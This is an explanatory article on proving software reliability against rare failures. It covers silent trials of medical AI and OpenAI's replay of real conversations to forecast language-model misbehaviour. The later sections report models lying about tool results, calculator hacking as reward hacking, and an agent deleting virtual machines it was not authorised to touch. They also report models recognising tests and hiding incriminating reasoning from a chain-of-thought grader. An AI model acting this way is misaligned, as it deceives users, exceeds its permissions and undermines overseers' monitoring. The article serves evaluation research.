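Some systems have to be so reliable that no practical test could show that they meet the requirement. Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA, considered software for uses such as aircraft control, where the chance of failure during a ten-hour mission might have to be one in a billion. Such a system fails about once in ten billion hours, so one copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average.

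Even then, the engineers would have seen only one failure, which is weak evidence about the rate. To distinguish this system reliably from one that fails ten times as often, they would need to wait for three failures, which would take 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Engineers might do better by repairing bugs as they appear, plotting how far each repair reduces the failure rate, and extending the line to predict when the software will be good enough. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment on six programs. As the researchers removed bugs from one program, its failure rate fell over six successive measurements from 98% of inputs to less than 0.1%. On average, each repair cut the rate to about a quarter of its previous value. If that trend continued, the program would be reliable enough after 23 repairs.

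The engineers can't repair a bug until they see it cause a failure. According to the trend, the 23rd bug would cause a failure only once in about 100 trillion inputs. At ten inputs a second, finding it would take about 340,000 years. Across the six programs, the estimated time to find the last bug ranged from 45,000 to 680,000 years. These figures assume that the trend continues at failure rates far below any the researchers had measured.

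Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that engineers can test quickly. A flight control computer handles at least ten inputs a second, so a ten-hour mission includes at least 360,000 chances to fail. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer chances, so each input can have a much higher failure rate without exceeding the limit. If engineers can test each input in a tenth of a second, the expected time to this system's first failure falls from 1.14 million years to 1.3 years. For a system that receives one input a month, the expected time is 16 days.

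They warn that this is optimistic, because slow systems usually take longer to process each input and someone has to check the answer. Still, the reactor software that Littlewood and Wright describe is a real case of this kind. It acts only in an emergency, and a simulator can produce thousands of emergencies. Its target of one failure in 1,000 was also much easier to test, because the reactor had other protection, including a simple backup system that didn't rely on software.

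A busy online service has a different advantage because it receives so many inputs. If a service handles a billion requests a day and its engineers shadow all of them for three days without seeing a failure, they can conclude with 95% confidence that the failure rate is at most one a day. Shadowing every request would be expensive for a large language model, and the calculation assumes that the three billion requests are independent and that the failure rate stays the same.

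### When the failure rate changes

The formula works with an average failure rate as long as the test inputs follow the operational profile. It can mislead engineers who test only part of that profile.

Suppose the mail filter fails on one message in 10,000 on the last day of each month, when the firm sends out invoices, and never fails on other days. If the mail is spread evenly over 30 days, the average failure rate is 1 in 300,000. A million messages drawn from the whole month have a 96% chance of including a failure. A million messages from the tenth will include none, so the rule of three would give an upper bound of three failures per million. That bound is correct for the tenth, but the failure rate on the last day is about 33 times higher.

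### When the inputs resemble each other

Failures often come in groups. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons. One failure may corrupt the software's internal state and make the next more likely. Conditions may get harder, as when an aircraft flies into bad weather. Or a series of similar inputs may all fall in a range that the software handles badly.

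Suppose a system fails on one input in 10,000 on average, but nine out of ten failures are followed immediately by another. The failures then come in bursts of about ten, so bursts are ten times rarer than failures. In the model of linked failures that Salako and Zhao use, a test of 30,000 consecutive inputs has a 74% chance of showing no failures, compared with 5% if failures were independent. In the extreme case, the first outcome determines all the others, so the system has a 99.99% chance of passing whether the test has ten inputs or ten billion.

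The same problem can arise when a fault affects only some customers. Suppose 1% of customers use an unusual setting, and the fault makes the system fail on 1 in 100 of their requests. The overall failure rate is then 1 in 10,000.

If the engineers test one request from each of a million customers, they can expect about 100 failures and are practically certain to see at least one. If the million requests instead come from only 100 customers, with 10,000 requests each, any customer who has the setting will almost certainly cause a failure. But there is a 37% chance that none of the 100 has it, and then all million requests will succeed. The engineers would do equally well testing one request from each of 10,000 customers, which also has a 37% chance of producing no failures.

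Survey statisticians have a formula for this. *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026) credits it to Kish, who published it in 1965. When inputs come in groups of m, the design effect is

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ, the intra-class correlation, is the share of all the variation in outcomes that is due to differences between groups. Dividing the number of inputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent inputs that would be equally informative. In the example, ρ is about 0.01 and m is 10,000, so the design effect is about 100 and a million requests are worth about 10,000.

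The loss depends heavily on ρ, as the results for a clean test of a million requests from 100 equally active customers show:

| ρ | Effective sample size | Highest failure rate compatible with a clean test (95% confidence) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 3 per million |
| 0.001 | 91,000 | 33 per million |
| 0.01 | 9,900 | 300 per million |
| 0.1 | 1,000 | 3,000 per million |
| 1 | 100 | 30,000 per million |

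In the last row, each customer's requests either all succeed or all fail, so the engineers have effectively run only 100 tests, one per customer. They can rule out only a problem that affects more than about 3% of customers.

Grouping can greatly increase the standard error in real evaluations of language models. Miller examined DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. Questions about the same passage tend to be easy or hard together. Allowing for this tripled the standard error, so the 9,622 questions gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only about 10%.

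Failures can also depend on small details. Kim and colleagues tested language models on large sets of maths problems, where each set varied only the names and numbers in one problem. In one set, about 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures were on versions that included the fraction 2/7, where the model tended to get the multiplication wrong. A tester who wrote thousands of versions of that problem without using 2/7 would have missed most of the failures.

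Engineers can estimate ρ if they have seen enough failures to tell whether these come from the same few customers. After a test with no failures, they can't tell whether its million requests were equivalent to a million independent requests or only a hundred. The safest course is to assume the worst case, in which a customer's requests all pass or fail together, and count customers instead of requests, or to test a few requests from each of many customers instead of many requests from a few.

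## What shadow testing can and cannot observe

The sample sizes above assume that someone recognises every failure. In a shadow test, engineers copy a live input, run both versions on it, stop the new version from acting, compare the outputs and grade the differences. They can miss a failure at any of these steps.

Some of the best recent evidence comes from hospitals, which use shadow tests to try out medical AI. They usually call these tests silent trials, though *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) gives "shadow trial" as another name. The model runs on real patients' data, but the clinicians treating them don't see its output.

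### Copying the input

To save money, the engineers testing the mail filter might copy only one message in a hundred. If they choose the messages at random, the formulas still hold for this smaller test. But the test can miss failures if the copying program systematically skips some messages, such as very large ones, those that arrive when it is overloaded, or mail from customers who haven't agreed to its use in testing. If everyone who writes in the small language belongs to that last group, the rare letter never reaches the new filter, and the log will show no failures however long the test runs.

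A shadow test also misses inputs that occur only outside its dates. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a silent trial of a model that predicts how long heart patients will stay at Great Ormond Street, a children's hospital in London. The trial covered admissions from 1 January to 30 June 2024, so it could not have revealed a fault that only autumn admissions trigger.

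Equipment can change even more slowly. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* collected data on 498 breast X-ray systems in the UK. Their settings, radiation doses and image-processing software varied, and the software versions changed over time. The audit didn't measure how these differences affect AI, but a one-month test at a few sites would cover only the software versions in use there that month.

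### Running both versions

Both versions should start from the same state, but the test setup often prevents this. Suppose the new filter stores notes on each sender and uses them to classify that sender's next message. If the shadow copy can't write to the production database, it has no notes of its own to read, so a fault in how it reads them will stay hidden until release.

In a conversation, the two versions diverge further with each turn. The user's second message responds to the old version's first reply, so the new version never receives the message that its own reply would have prompted. OpenAI's replay of past conversations has the same limit.

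Live data can still be more realistic than recorded data. *Development of a machine learning model to predict intensive care* tested two models that predict how many intensive care beds a hospital will need for patients having planned surgery. The larger model also used patients' pre-surgery assessments. These were less complete in the live data than in records extracted later, which suggests that staff had filled some of the information in afterwards. The larger model's performance fell further on live data. Replaying the extracted records would have given it information that it wouldn't have had at the time.

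### Blocking the new version's actions

Sometimes the consequence of an action triggers the failure. Suppose a new payment program pays twice if the bank is slow to confirm the first payment. In the shadow test, the engineers block real payments and use a stand-in for the bank that confirms each one immediately. The program never waits for confirmation, so the test doesn't trigger the double payment.

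Robots have a similar problem because only one version can control an arm at a time. *Governed Capability Evolution* proposes running the shadow version in a parallel simulator. If the simulator leaves out motor wear, the test can't show how the shadow version would perform with a worn motor.

In medicine, shadow testing often can't observe the outcome that matters most. *Large Language Model Recommendations for Empiric Antibiotics Versus Clinician Prescribing* compared a language model's antibiotic choices with doctors' choices in 493 past hospital admissions. The model followed a set of prescribing standards more closely than the doctors did. But its choices didn't affect which drugs patients received, so the study couldn't show whether those choices would have helped or harmed them. *AI as an intervention* suggests that a silent trial could measure an earlier outcome that is correlated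 with the one doctors care about. This is useful on average, but the correlation may not hold in a rare case.

One advantage of blocking the model's influence is that the model can't change the outcome it predicts. If doctors act on a warning and prevent the event, the warning looks like a false alarm. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, describes research on successful models that appeared to get worse for this reason.

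### Comparing the outputs

Comparing the new version with the old one is easy because nobody needs to know the right answer, but it finds only differences between them. If both filters use the same software library to read text, and the library misreads the rare letter, both will label the message as junk and the log will record that they agree. The comparison may therefore be enough for engineers who only want to know whether the new version is worse, but it doesn't help them determine whether it is safe.

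Checking results against a separate reference can reveal a shared fault. *Development to implementation to evaluation* (Morrison, Overley and colleagues, 2026) describes a silent test at Emory Healthcare, a group of hospitals in Georgia. The tested algorithm uses temperature, heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure to sort patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, into four groups. One of these groups may do better with a different type of intravenous fluid.

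The researchers ran the algorithm silently on 25 randomly selected patients and also calculated each patient's group outside the hospital's record system. Four patients had missing vital signs, which the record system had replaced with zeros, and the algorithm had assigned these patients to groups anyway. Comparing two versions of the algorithm could have missed this error, because both could have received the zeros and agreed perfectly.

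A shadow test that lasts a few weeks ends before some of the evidence needed to judge a system's outputs is available. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* tested a Google system on 115,973 past mammograms (breast X-rays) with 39 months of follow-up. The system detected 25% of interval cancers, which are cancers diagnosed between screenings. If the researchers had used only the original screening decisions as their reference, many of these detections would have looked like false alarms.

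### Grading with an imperfect grader

A failure counts in the results only if it occurs and the grader flags it. For each input, the chance of both is p × s, the failure rate multiplied by the grader's sensitivity. The number of inputs needed for a 95% chance of at least one flagged failure is therefore about

n = 3 / (p × s)

For a failure that occurs once in 100,000 inputs, this gives:

| Sensitivity of the grader | Inputs for a 95% chance of a flagged failure |
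|---|---|
| 1 | 300,000 |
| 0.9 | 333,000 |
| 0.5 | 600,000 |
| 0.1 | 3 million |
| 0.01 | 30 million |

The zero-failure bound rises in the same way, to 3/(n × s). If a million inputs produce no flags but the grader misses half of all failures, the bound is six per million instead of three.

The formula assumes that the grader is equally likely to catch every failure, but many graders have blind spots. Suppose there are ten equally common kinds of failure, and the grader always catches nine of them but never the tenth. Its average sensitivity is 0.9, but no number of inputs will reveal the tenth kind.

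Engineers can estimate the grader's sensitivity, s, by testing it on known failures. Even if it catches 20 of 20, its true sensitivity could be as low as 86% at 95% confidence. It may also do worse on new failures, because the test includes only failures that somebody has already recognised.

### When most alarms are false

False alarms are often a bigger obstacle than missed failures. Suppose p is 1 in 100,000, s is 0.9 and the false alarm rate f is 1 in 1,000. A million inputs then cause about ten failures, and the grader flags about nine of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,990 correct outputs, so fewer than 1% of its alarms are real.

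The share of alarms that are real is

(p × s) / (p × s + (1 − p) × f)

For half of the alarms to be real, the grader could wrongly flag only about nine correct outputs in a million.

The engineers can't learn much from the total number of alarms either. A version without the fault would produce about 1,000 alarms, and the count typically varies by about 32 from one test to the next, so nine more would not stand out. Even if the engineers knew f exactly, they would need about 50 million inputs before the extra alarms were twice the typical variation.

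A flag is more likely to be correct when the problem is more common. In the mammogram study, Google's system wrongly flagged 5.7% of cases without cancer, 57 times the false alarm rate in the example. But it detected 9.33 cancers per 1,000 women, so about one flag in seven was correct.

The filter's grader can be useful despite its false alarms if a person reviews the outputs it flags. It flags about 1,009 out of a million. At five minutes each, one employee could check them in 84 hours, or about two weeks, while checking all million would take about 40 years. The reviewer should find the nine real failures among the flagged outputs, and one is enough to prove that the fault exists.

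This is practical only if the first grader rarely flags correct outputs. If it flagged one in 20, there would be 50,000 false alarms, which would take about two years to check.

The second reviewer also needs information or skills that the first grader lacks. A person who reads the small language can see that a deleted message was wanted, while a second copy of the same grading program would repeat the first one's mistakes. A second review can't recover the tenth failure, because the first grader never flagged it.

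Human reviewers make mistakes too. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events* (Gallifant, Chen and colleagues, 2026), 17 research staff looked for side effects of cancer treatment in 20 clinical notes. Their agreement on the severity of current side effects was between 0.22 and 0.51, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

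When the staff could see a language model's answers, their agreement rose to between 0.82 and 0.85. They also got every detail right somewhat more often, but their accuracy on severity did not clearly improve. Some of the extra agreement may have come from staff accepting the model's answers. A reviewer who sees the first grader's reasoning may do the same, so it is safer to collect the reviewer's opinion before showing them the first grader's.

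Crashes are much easier to grade than wrong answers. A simple program can detect that another program has stopped, whatever the input, so s is close to 1 and f is close to 0. The engineers therefore need hardly any extra inputs, and they can investigate every alarm. The main risk is that the comparison program skips any input for which one version gave no output, and so discards the crashes.

A wrong answer can look normal to anyone who doesn't know the right one. When the algorithm at Emory received zeros, it returned a wrong but plausible group, and the staff found the mistake only because they had calculated the groups separately. They would have noticed immediately if the zeros had crashed the algorithm.

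### Robot upgrades with planted faults

The experiment in *Governed Capability Evolution* took place entirely in a physics simulator, using a robot arm with three skills: grasping, aligning and placing objects. For each skill, the researchers created six sound upgrades and eight deliberately faulty ones, so 24 of the 42 upgrades (57%) were faulty. Some of the faulty upgrades required inputs in a different format, some requested wider permissions and some behaved less safely. Six were only slightly worse than the old version on several measures. Sandbox tests accounted for 60% of the detections and shadow deployment for 40%.

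An initial compatibility check blocked 18 of the 24 faulty upgrades and none of the sound ones. The six marginal upgrades passed, which left the later stages to catch them.

The researchers added disturbances such as noise and delays to the sandbox. They compared sandbox and shadow testing five times, using different random numbers each time. On average, the sandbox tests made 48 detections: 24 of behaviour drifting towards the limits of what the policy allowed, 18 of stalls and 6 of a weakened ability to recover from failure.

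Shadow testing added 17 detections of policy drift, some stalls and 8 cases of unstable retrying. The sandbox tests missed every case of unstable retrying because it appeared only under live timing. The percentages are of detections rather than faulty upgrades, since one upgrade can cause several detections.

The researchers also estimated that without the shadow stage, about 6.2% of the upgrades that went into use would have behaved unsafely, compared with none when every stage was in place. They calculated this mainly from recordings of the full process and checked it with a smaller set of new runs.

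More than half of the upgrades had planted faults, and the faulty ones misbehaved often. One of the hardest faults to catch raised the anomaly rate by four percentage points, just below the initial check's threshold of five. That increase adds one anomaly per 25 tasks on average, so there is a 95% chance of at least one extra anomaly within 74 tasks.

The experiment's design called for 150 tasks per condition in each run. A failure that occurs once in 10,000 tasks would have a 1.5% chance of appearing in 150. The researchers also compared versions mainly by averages, such as the success rate and the number of retries, and they acknowledge that these leave out rare events.

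### What silent trials in hospitals have found

Silent trials have also mostly revealed common problems, some of them severe. *The silent trial* (2022) describes a model that predicts which infants with a swollen kidney have an obstruction. In earlier tests, the model scored an infant with an obstruction higher than one without 90% of the time. In the silent trial this fell to 50%, no better than chance.

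The researchers found that the infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all changed. After they corrected for these differences, the figure recovered to between 85% and 91% in two further silent datasets.

Google's mammogram system ran silently on 9,266 cases at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service. According to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, the new data differed enough from the old that the system needed a new threshold for flagging a case.

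Gallifant and colleagues ran their language-model system silently on 884 clinical notes from May to July 2025. They measured its performance with an F1 score, which combines missed cases and false alarms into a number from 0 to 1. The system had scored 0.92 for detecting current side effects in older notes and scored 0.72 in the silent trial, though the second score also covered judgements about cause and certainty. The system made 36 judgements about each note, so its 31,824 judgements are less informative than the same number of independent tests would be.

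Performance doesn't always fall so far. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports only a modest decline for a model that predicts deaths after surgery. El Arab and colleagues also cite a study in which a silently running model stayed stable while conditions at the hospital changed.

Trials of this size can't reveal much about rare failures. If the cases are independent, these are the lowest failure rates that would have a 95% chance of causing at least one failure during each trial:

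| Silent trial | Cases | Lowest failure rate likely to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Google's mammogram system | 9,266 | 1 in 3,100 |
| Length of stay at Great Ormond Street | 1,052 | 1 in 350 |
| Side effects of cancer treatment | 884 | 1 in 300 |
| Emory's sepsis algorithm, first round | 25 | 1 in 9 |

Even when a failure occurs, an average score can hide it. If Google's system failed on every woman in a group that made up 1% of cases, its overall accuracy would fall by at most one percentage point. *Boundary-stratified safety evaluation of large language models for clinical decision support* gives the real example of pulse oximeters, which estimate the oxygen in a patient's blood. They gave inaccurate readings for Black patients, and for decades their overall performance figures did not reveal it.

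For such reasons, some medical guidance also calls for other tests. *A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* recommends a silent stage because it includes the real mix of patients. The guide also recommends stress tests on unusual images, such as scans badly distorted by metal, before clinicians start using the system.

There are no formal guidelines for silent trials. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a review that found large differences in how researchers run them. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others did not report how the model performed in a clinical setting.

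The trial at Emory shows how much a small silent test can miss. Missing vital signs affected 4 of the first 25 patients, and a problem that common had about a 99% chance of appearing at least once in a sample that size. After the staff fixed it, the algorithm classified another 25 patients correctly, but that result is still compatible with a failure rate of up to 11%. The trial then screened 361,522 emergency visits and found 8,395 eligible patients.

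Morrison and colleagues mention as a remaining weakness that the algorithm accepts any number as a vital sign, even an impossible one. A nurse who leaves out a decimal point could record a temperature of 986 degrees. If one patient in 1,000 had an error like this, about eight of the 8,395 eligible patients would have one, but the two silent rounds together would have had about a 5% chance of including any such patient.

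## Replaying real conversations through an unreleased language model

Even Google's silent trial in British hospitals covered only 9,266 cases. A company with a popular chatbot can replay far more conversations than that, because it already has them. In June 2026, OpenAI published a replay method called Deployment Simulation. Williams and colleagues developed the method and tested it on about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations, comparing their forecasts with how the models behaved after release.

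### From a conversation to a forecast

The researchers draw user messages at random from the recent traffic of a model already in use. An unreleased candidate model writes a new reply to each message, with the earlier conversation as context.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked, and the researchers add any important ones to their list. They then finalize the instructions for each grader and count how often each kind of misbehaviour occurs. If 20 replies out of 200,000 contain harassment, the forecast is 10 per 100,000. After release, they run the same graders on the model's real replies to see how close the forecast was.

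The study covered about 700,000 conversations from GPT-5.4 and about 200,000 each from GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. It excluded business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who hadn't let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. A failure that only an attached file triggers therefore could not appear.

The study tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour. Eleven involved harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the other nine involved deception, such as lying about what a tool had returned. The grader was another language model, GPT-5 Thinking. To judge deception, it also read the candidate's chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes before its reply.

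The simulation covers only one reply per conversation, but in early experiments, simulating more turns didn't noticeably improve the estimates.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Williams and colleagues registered their forecasts for GPT-5.4 on 6 March 2026, before its release. After the release they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the outcomes until the next day, so the final forecasts were blind, although the model was already in use. The team made its forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 retrospectively.

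Across all the forecasts, the median error was a factor of 1.5. If the real rate was 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be 15 or 6.7.

The researchers also compared the simulation with Challenging Prompts, a test that OpenAI already used for release decisions. It uses prompts from real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. For the kinds of content this test covers, the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 from one model to the next in 13 cases. The simulation predicted the direction of the change in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in 7.

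Three of the older test's six misses involved extremist content. No model failed on any of the test's extremism prompts, so it couldn't detect a change, even when the real rate rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1.

The simulation had more trouble beating a simpler forecast, which assumes that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one and takes no effort to make. The results did not support the team's prediction that the simulation would be more accurate than this forecast for GPT-5.4. The simulation scored better in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average score was slightly worse.

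It did better where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, winning in 8 of 11 categories, compared with 3 of 9 where the rate changed less. This pattern is partly built in, because the old rate is bound to be a good forecast when little changes and a bad one when a lot does. Before release, the developer doesn't know which categories will change. The simulation's main use is to give a warning about that, and for GPT-5.4 its warnings were mixed, as these examples from Williams and colleagues show:

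| Behaviour (cases per 100,000 replies) | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Extremist content | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricating facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

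The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as its predecessor. It also predicted declines in the last three behaviours, but all three became more common.

After seeing the outcomes, the team found and corrected two mistakes in its comparisons. Both corrections made the simulation look less impressive. The simulation still forecast rates better than Challenging Prompts did in six of nine categories, but the researchers no longer treat that result as a confirmed prediction.

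### Calculator hacking

In calculator hacking, a model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. It is a form of reward hacking, in which a model learns to do something that scores well in training but isn't what its developers wanted. Calculator hacking first appeared in GPT-5.1 and was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour the researchers knew of in the ChatGPT traffic they studied.

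The researchers later simulated GPT-5.1's release using conversations from GPT-5 and found calculator hacking. This is encouraging because it shows that old conversations can bring out a fault the old model didn't have. But calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 had the highest rate of any misaligned behaviour in the study, so it was easy to detect. The researchers also already knew about it when they ran the audit, and they call the result limited evidence of how sensitive the audit is.

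For GPT-5.4, the simulation underestimated the rate of calculator hacking by a factor of 21. The sample was too large for chance to explain the gap. At the real rate, 200,000 replies would contain about 70 cases, but the forecast rate would give only about three. Something about the test must have made the behaviour less common.

### An unfaithful test or different inputs

The forecast could have been wrong because the test environment differed from the real one, or because people sent GPT-5.4 different messages from those they had sent GPT-5.2. To separate these causes after the release, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. The model and inputs were then the same as in real use, so any remaining difference, apart from chance, had to come from the test environment. To measure the effect of the inputs, they compared this replay with the earlier one, which had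 used GPT-5.2 conversations.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The researchers suspect the main cause was that they had generated the test replies with different software from the system that serves users. They have since fixed this. A test could miss Anthropic's batch-size fault in the same way.

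The small effect of the inputs supports using replay, but it was measured over a period when the models' capabilities did not change drastically. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming that the method would still work after such a change. Rates also drifted while a single model was in use. In the median category, they varied more during that time than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also adjusting the models' standing instructions. Using only the most recent conversations would probably have given better forecasts.

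A developer can check the environment before a release by replaying the current model's conversations through the current model. OpenAI did this with GPT-5.5 before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour. But this check could miss a flaw in the environment that affects only the new model.

OpenAI also published forecasts for GPT-5.5, but then changed the simulation so much that it couldn't fairly compare those forecasts with the real rates. So when GPT-5.6 came out, GPT-5.4 was still the only model whose blind forecasts OpenAI had checked.

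### How rare a failure the replay can find

OpenAI does not expect the method, as used in these experiments, to measure behaviour that occurs in fewer than 1 in 200,000 messages. It doesn't explain where this figure comes from, but it matches the roughly 200,000 conversations sampled from each of the three earlier models. A behaviour at that rate would appear once on average in a sample of that size. It would have to occur in about 1 in 67,000 messages to have a 95% chance of appearing at least once.

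The detection limit is higher for a new kind of misbehaviour, because somebody has to notice it without knowing what to look for. Williams and colleagues predicted that GPT-5.4 would show no new kind of misbehaviour in ChatGPT at a rate above about 0.003%, or 1 in 35,000. An appendix to their paper explains the calculation.

They assumed that the audit would catch any new kind of misbehaviour that occurred at least ten times in the sample. They allowed for up to ten new kinds and wanted at most a 5% chance of missing any of them, so each kind could have at most a 0.5% chance of occurring fewer than ten times. To meet that limit, a kind has to occur an average of 20 times in a sample of 700,000 conversations, which is a rate of 0.00286%.

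The audit found no new kind of misbehaviour, as the researchers had predicted. But those 700,000 conversations were GPT-5.4's real traffic, so this limit describes what OpenAI could find after the release. Before the release it had a sample of about 200,000 conversations from GPT-5.2, for which the same calculation gives a limit of 1 in 10,000:

| What the sample should show | Conversations | Lowest rate |
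|---|---|---|
| One case on average | 200,000 | 1 in 200,000 |
| At least one case, with 95% probability | 200,000 | 1 in 67,000 |
| Ten cases of every new kind, with 95% probability | 700,000 | 1 in 35,000 |
| Ten cases of every new kind, with 95% probability | 200,000 | 1 in 10,000 |

These limits also assume that the graders and the audit catch everything they are supposed to. OpenAI's test of a different grader, which looks for misbehaviour by coding agents and rates its severity from 0 to 4, suggests how much this matters. According to the system card for GPT-5.5, a document about the model's safety tests, the grader was given 21 real transcripts that staff had rated 3, and it rated the severity at least 3 in 97.6% of its attempts.

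The researchers tested how the grader would handle an unfamiliar kind of misbehaviour by removing the description of each known kind from its instructions in turn. The grader still rated 95% of the severe cases at least 2, but it rated fewer than half of them 3. At the time, human reviewers mainly looked at cases rated 3 or 4, so they might not have seen most cases of a new kind of misbehaviour.

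Much rarer failures are unlikely to appear at this scale. The failure in OpenAI's earlier example, which happens once in ten million conversations, has about a 9.5% chance of appearing in a million replays and about a 2% chance in 200,000.

OpenAI points out that developers can widen coverage by spending more on computing, without writing new tests. This works for failures that ordinary conversations trigger. For rarer failures, Williams and colleagues suggest replaying more of the conversations that are likely to go wrong, then correcting the estimate. Even that may not help if the trigger is a new tool that no past conversation could have used.

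### Models that recognise tests

If a model sometimes misbehaves, but only when its input shows no sign of being a test, then that absence is the trigger, and running more tests that contain such signs won't expose the misbehavior. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) reports that models' awareness of being tested has already affected the results of some alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

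Replay should reduce this problem because the messages come from real users. Williams and colleagues tested this on GPT-5.2. They gave complete conversations to a separate copy of the model and asked whether each was real or a test. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was undergoing an alignment test, and for metagaming, which is any reasoning about how somebody will grade or oversee the model.

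| Measure | Real traffic | Simulated traffic | Traditional evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate copy classed it as a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| Chain of thought mentioned an alignment test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2–26.8% (alignment evaluations only) |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.076% | 0.84–76% |

The traditional evaluations were easy to recognise from their format. Many used exam-style questions or asked for a file called "solution.py". In most of the real conversations that the model mistook for tests, users were trying out its abilities or asking for help with schoolwork.

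These results are strong evidence that GPT-5.2 couldn't distinguish simulated conversations from real ones. They don't show that a more capable model couldn't, and the difference may be easier to spot when the model uses tools.

### Agents that use tools

A coding agent may use tools hundreds of times in one session to read files, run programs or contact other services. A replay can't safely use live tools, so another language model imitates them. If its responses aren't realistic, the agent soon ends up in a situation that would never occur in real use.

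Williams and colleagues tested such an imitator on about 120,000 sessions in which OpenAI employees had used Codex, the company's coding agent. The imitator had access to the original session, so it could return the same result if the new agent ran the same command as the old one. It also had a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services.

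To measure realism, a language model acting as judge compared the real ending of a session with a simulated one and chose which was real. It chose the simulated ending 11.6% of the time when the imitator had no extra information, and 49.5% when the imitator had all of the information. Guessing would give 50%. In later tests of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, with a newer model as the judge, the figure was about 42%. The newer judge may have detected differences that the older one missed.

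The imitator can copy an unusual response, such as a service outage, if the original session included one. This is useful because unexpected tool failures often lead models to misbehave. But the original session helps less when the new agent takes different actions. The imitator then has to invent a plausible response, and it probably won't invent the strange one that would trigger a rare fault.

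The method has predicted at least one change in fairly common behaviour. Before releasing GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI simulated employees using it and found that it took severe unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5 did. When employees began using the model, monitoring showed an increase of similar size. In one real case, a user authorised the model to delete three virtual machines (computers simulated in software). It couldn't find them, so it chose three others without asking, stopped the programs running on them and deleted working files.

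OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a replay of 54,218 internal coding tasks with both GPT-5.6 Sol and its successor, Astra. The grader flagged 73 severe actions by Sol and 34 by Astra, a difference too large to be due to chance. It flagged none at the highest severity level, which covers actions that are part of a broader harmful plan. If the grader would catch every such action and the tasks are independent, the zero-failure bound on Astra's rate of these actions is about 1 in 18,000 tasks.

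However, Astra's chain of thought showed awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the simulated tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. Transformer, a publication that covers AI, raised the concern that Astra might be pretending to behave well to pass OpenAI's tests.

When OpenAI compared only the tasks in which neither model mentioned a test, Astra still had 57% fewer severe flags. This makes it less likely that test awareness explains the whole improvement, but it can't rule out awareness that the model didn't write down. OpenAI also found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its chain of thought. Because the grader relies on the chain of thought, it may have missed a larger share of Astra's misbehaviour than of Sol's, which would make the improvement look bigger than it was.

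### Replaying public conversations

Outside researchers can't easily check OpenAI's results because they don't have its users' conversations. Williams and colleagues therefore tried the same method with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older ChatGPT models in exchange for letting researchers publish their chats. The team replayed 100,000 of these conversations through each of three newer models.

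The average error was a factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's recent private conversations. When the researchers used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Outside researchers usually can't see a model's chain of thought either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar behaviour from 2.5 to 3.1, though that difference could be due to chance.

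*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) describes where WildChat works poorly. About two thirds of the conversations in the study had at most two user messages, and 3% were a single greeting. In the six categories most closely linked to agents, the prediction errors were about 37 times larger than in the others. Even so, replaying WildChat through GPT-5.1 produced calculator hacking at a rate similar to that in real use.

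They use the rule of three to calculate that a sample of 100,000 has a 95% chance of including at least one case of a behaviour that occurs at a rate of 0.003%. This rate matches the limit for new misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 only by coincidence, because that limit required ten cases of each new kind in a much larger sample, while this one requires a single case that the grader recognises.

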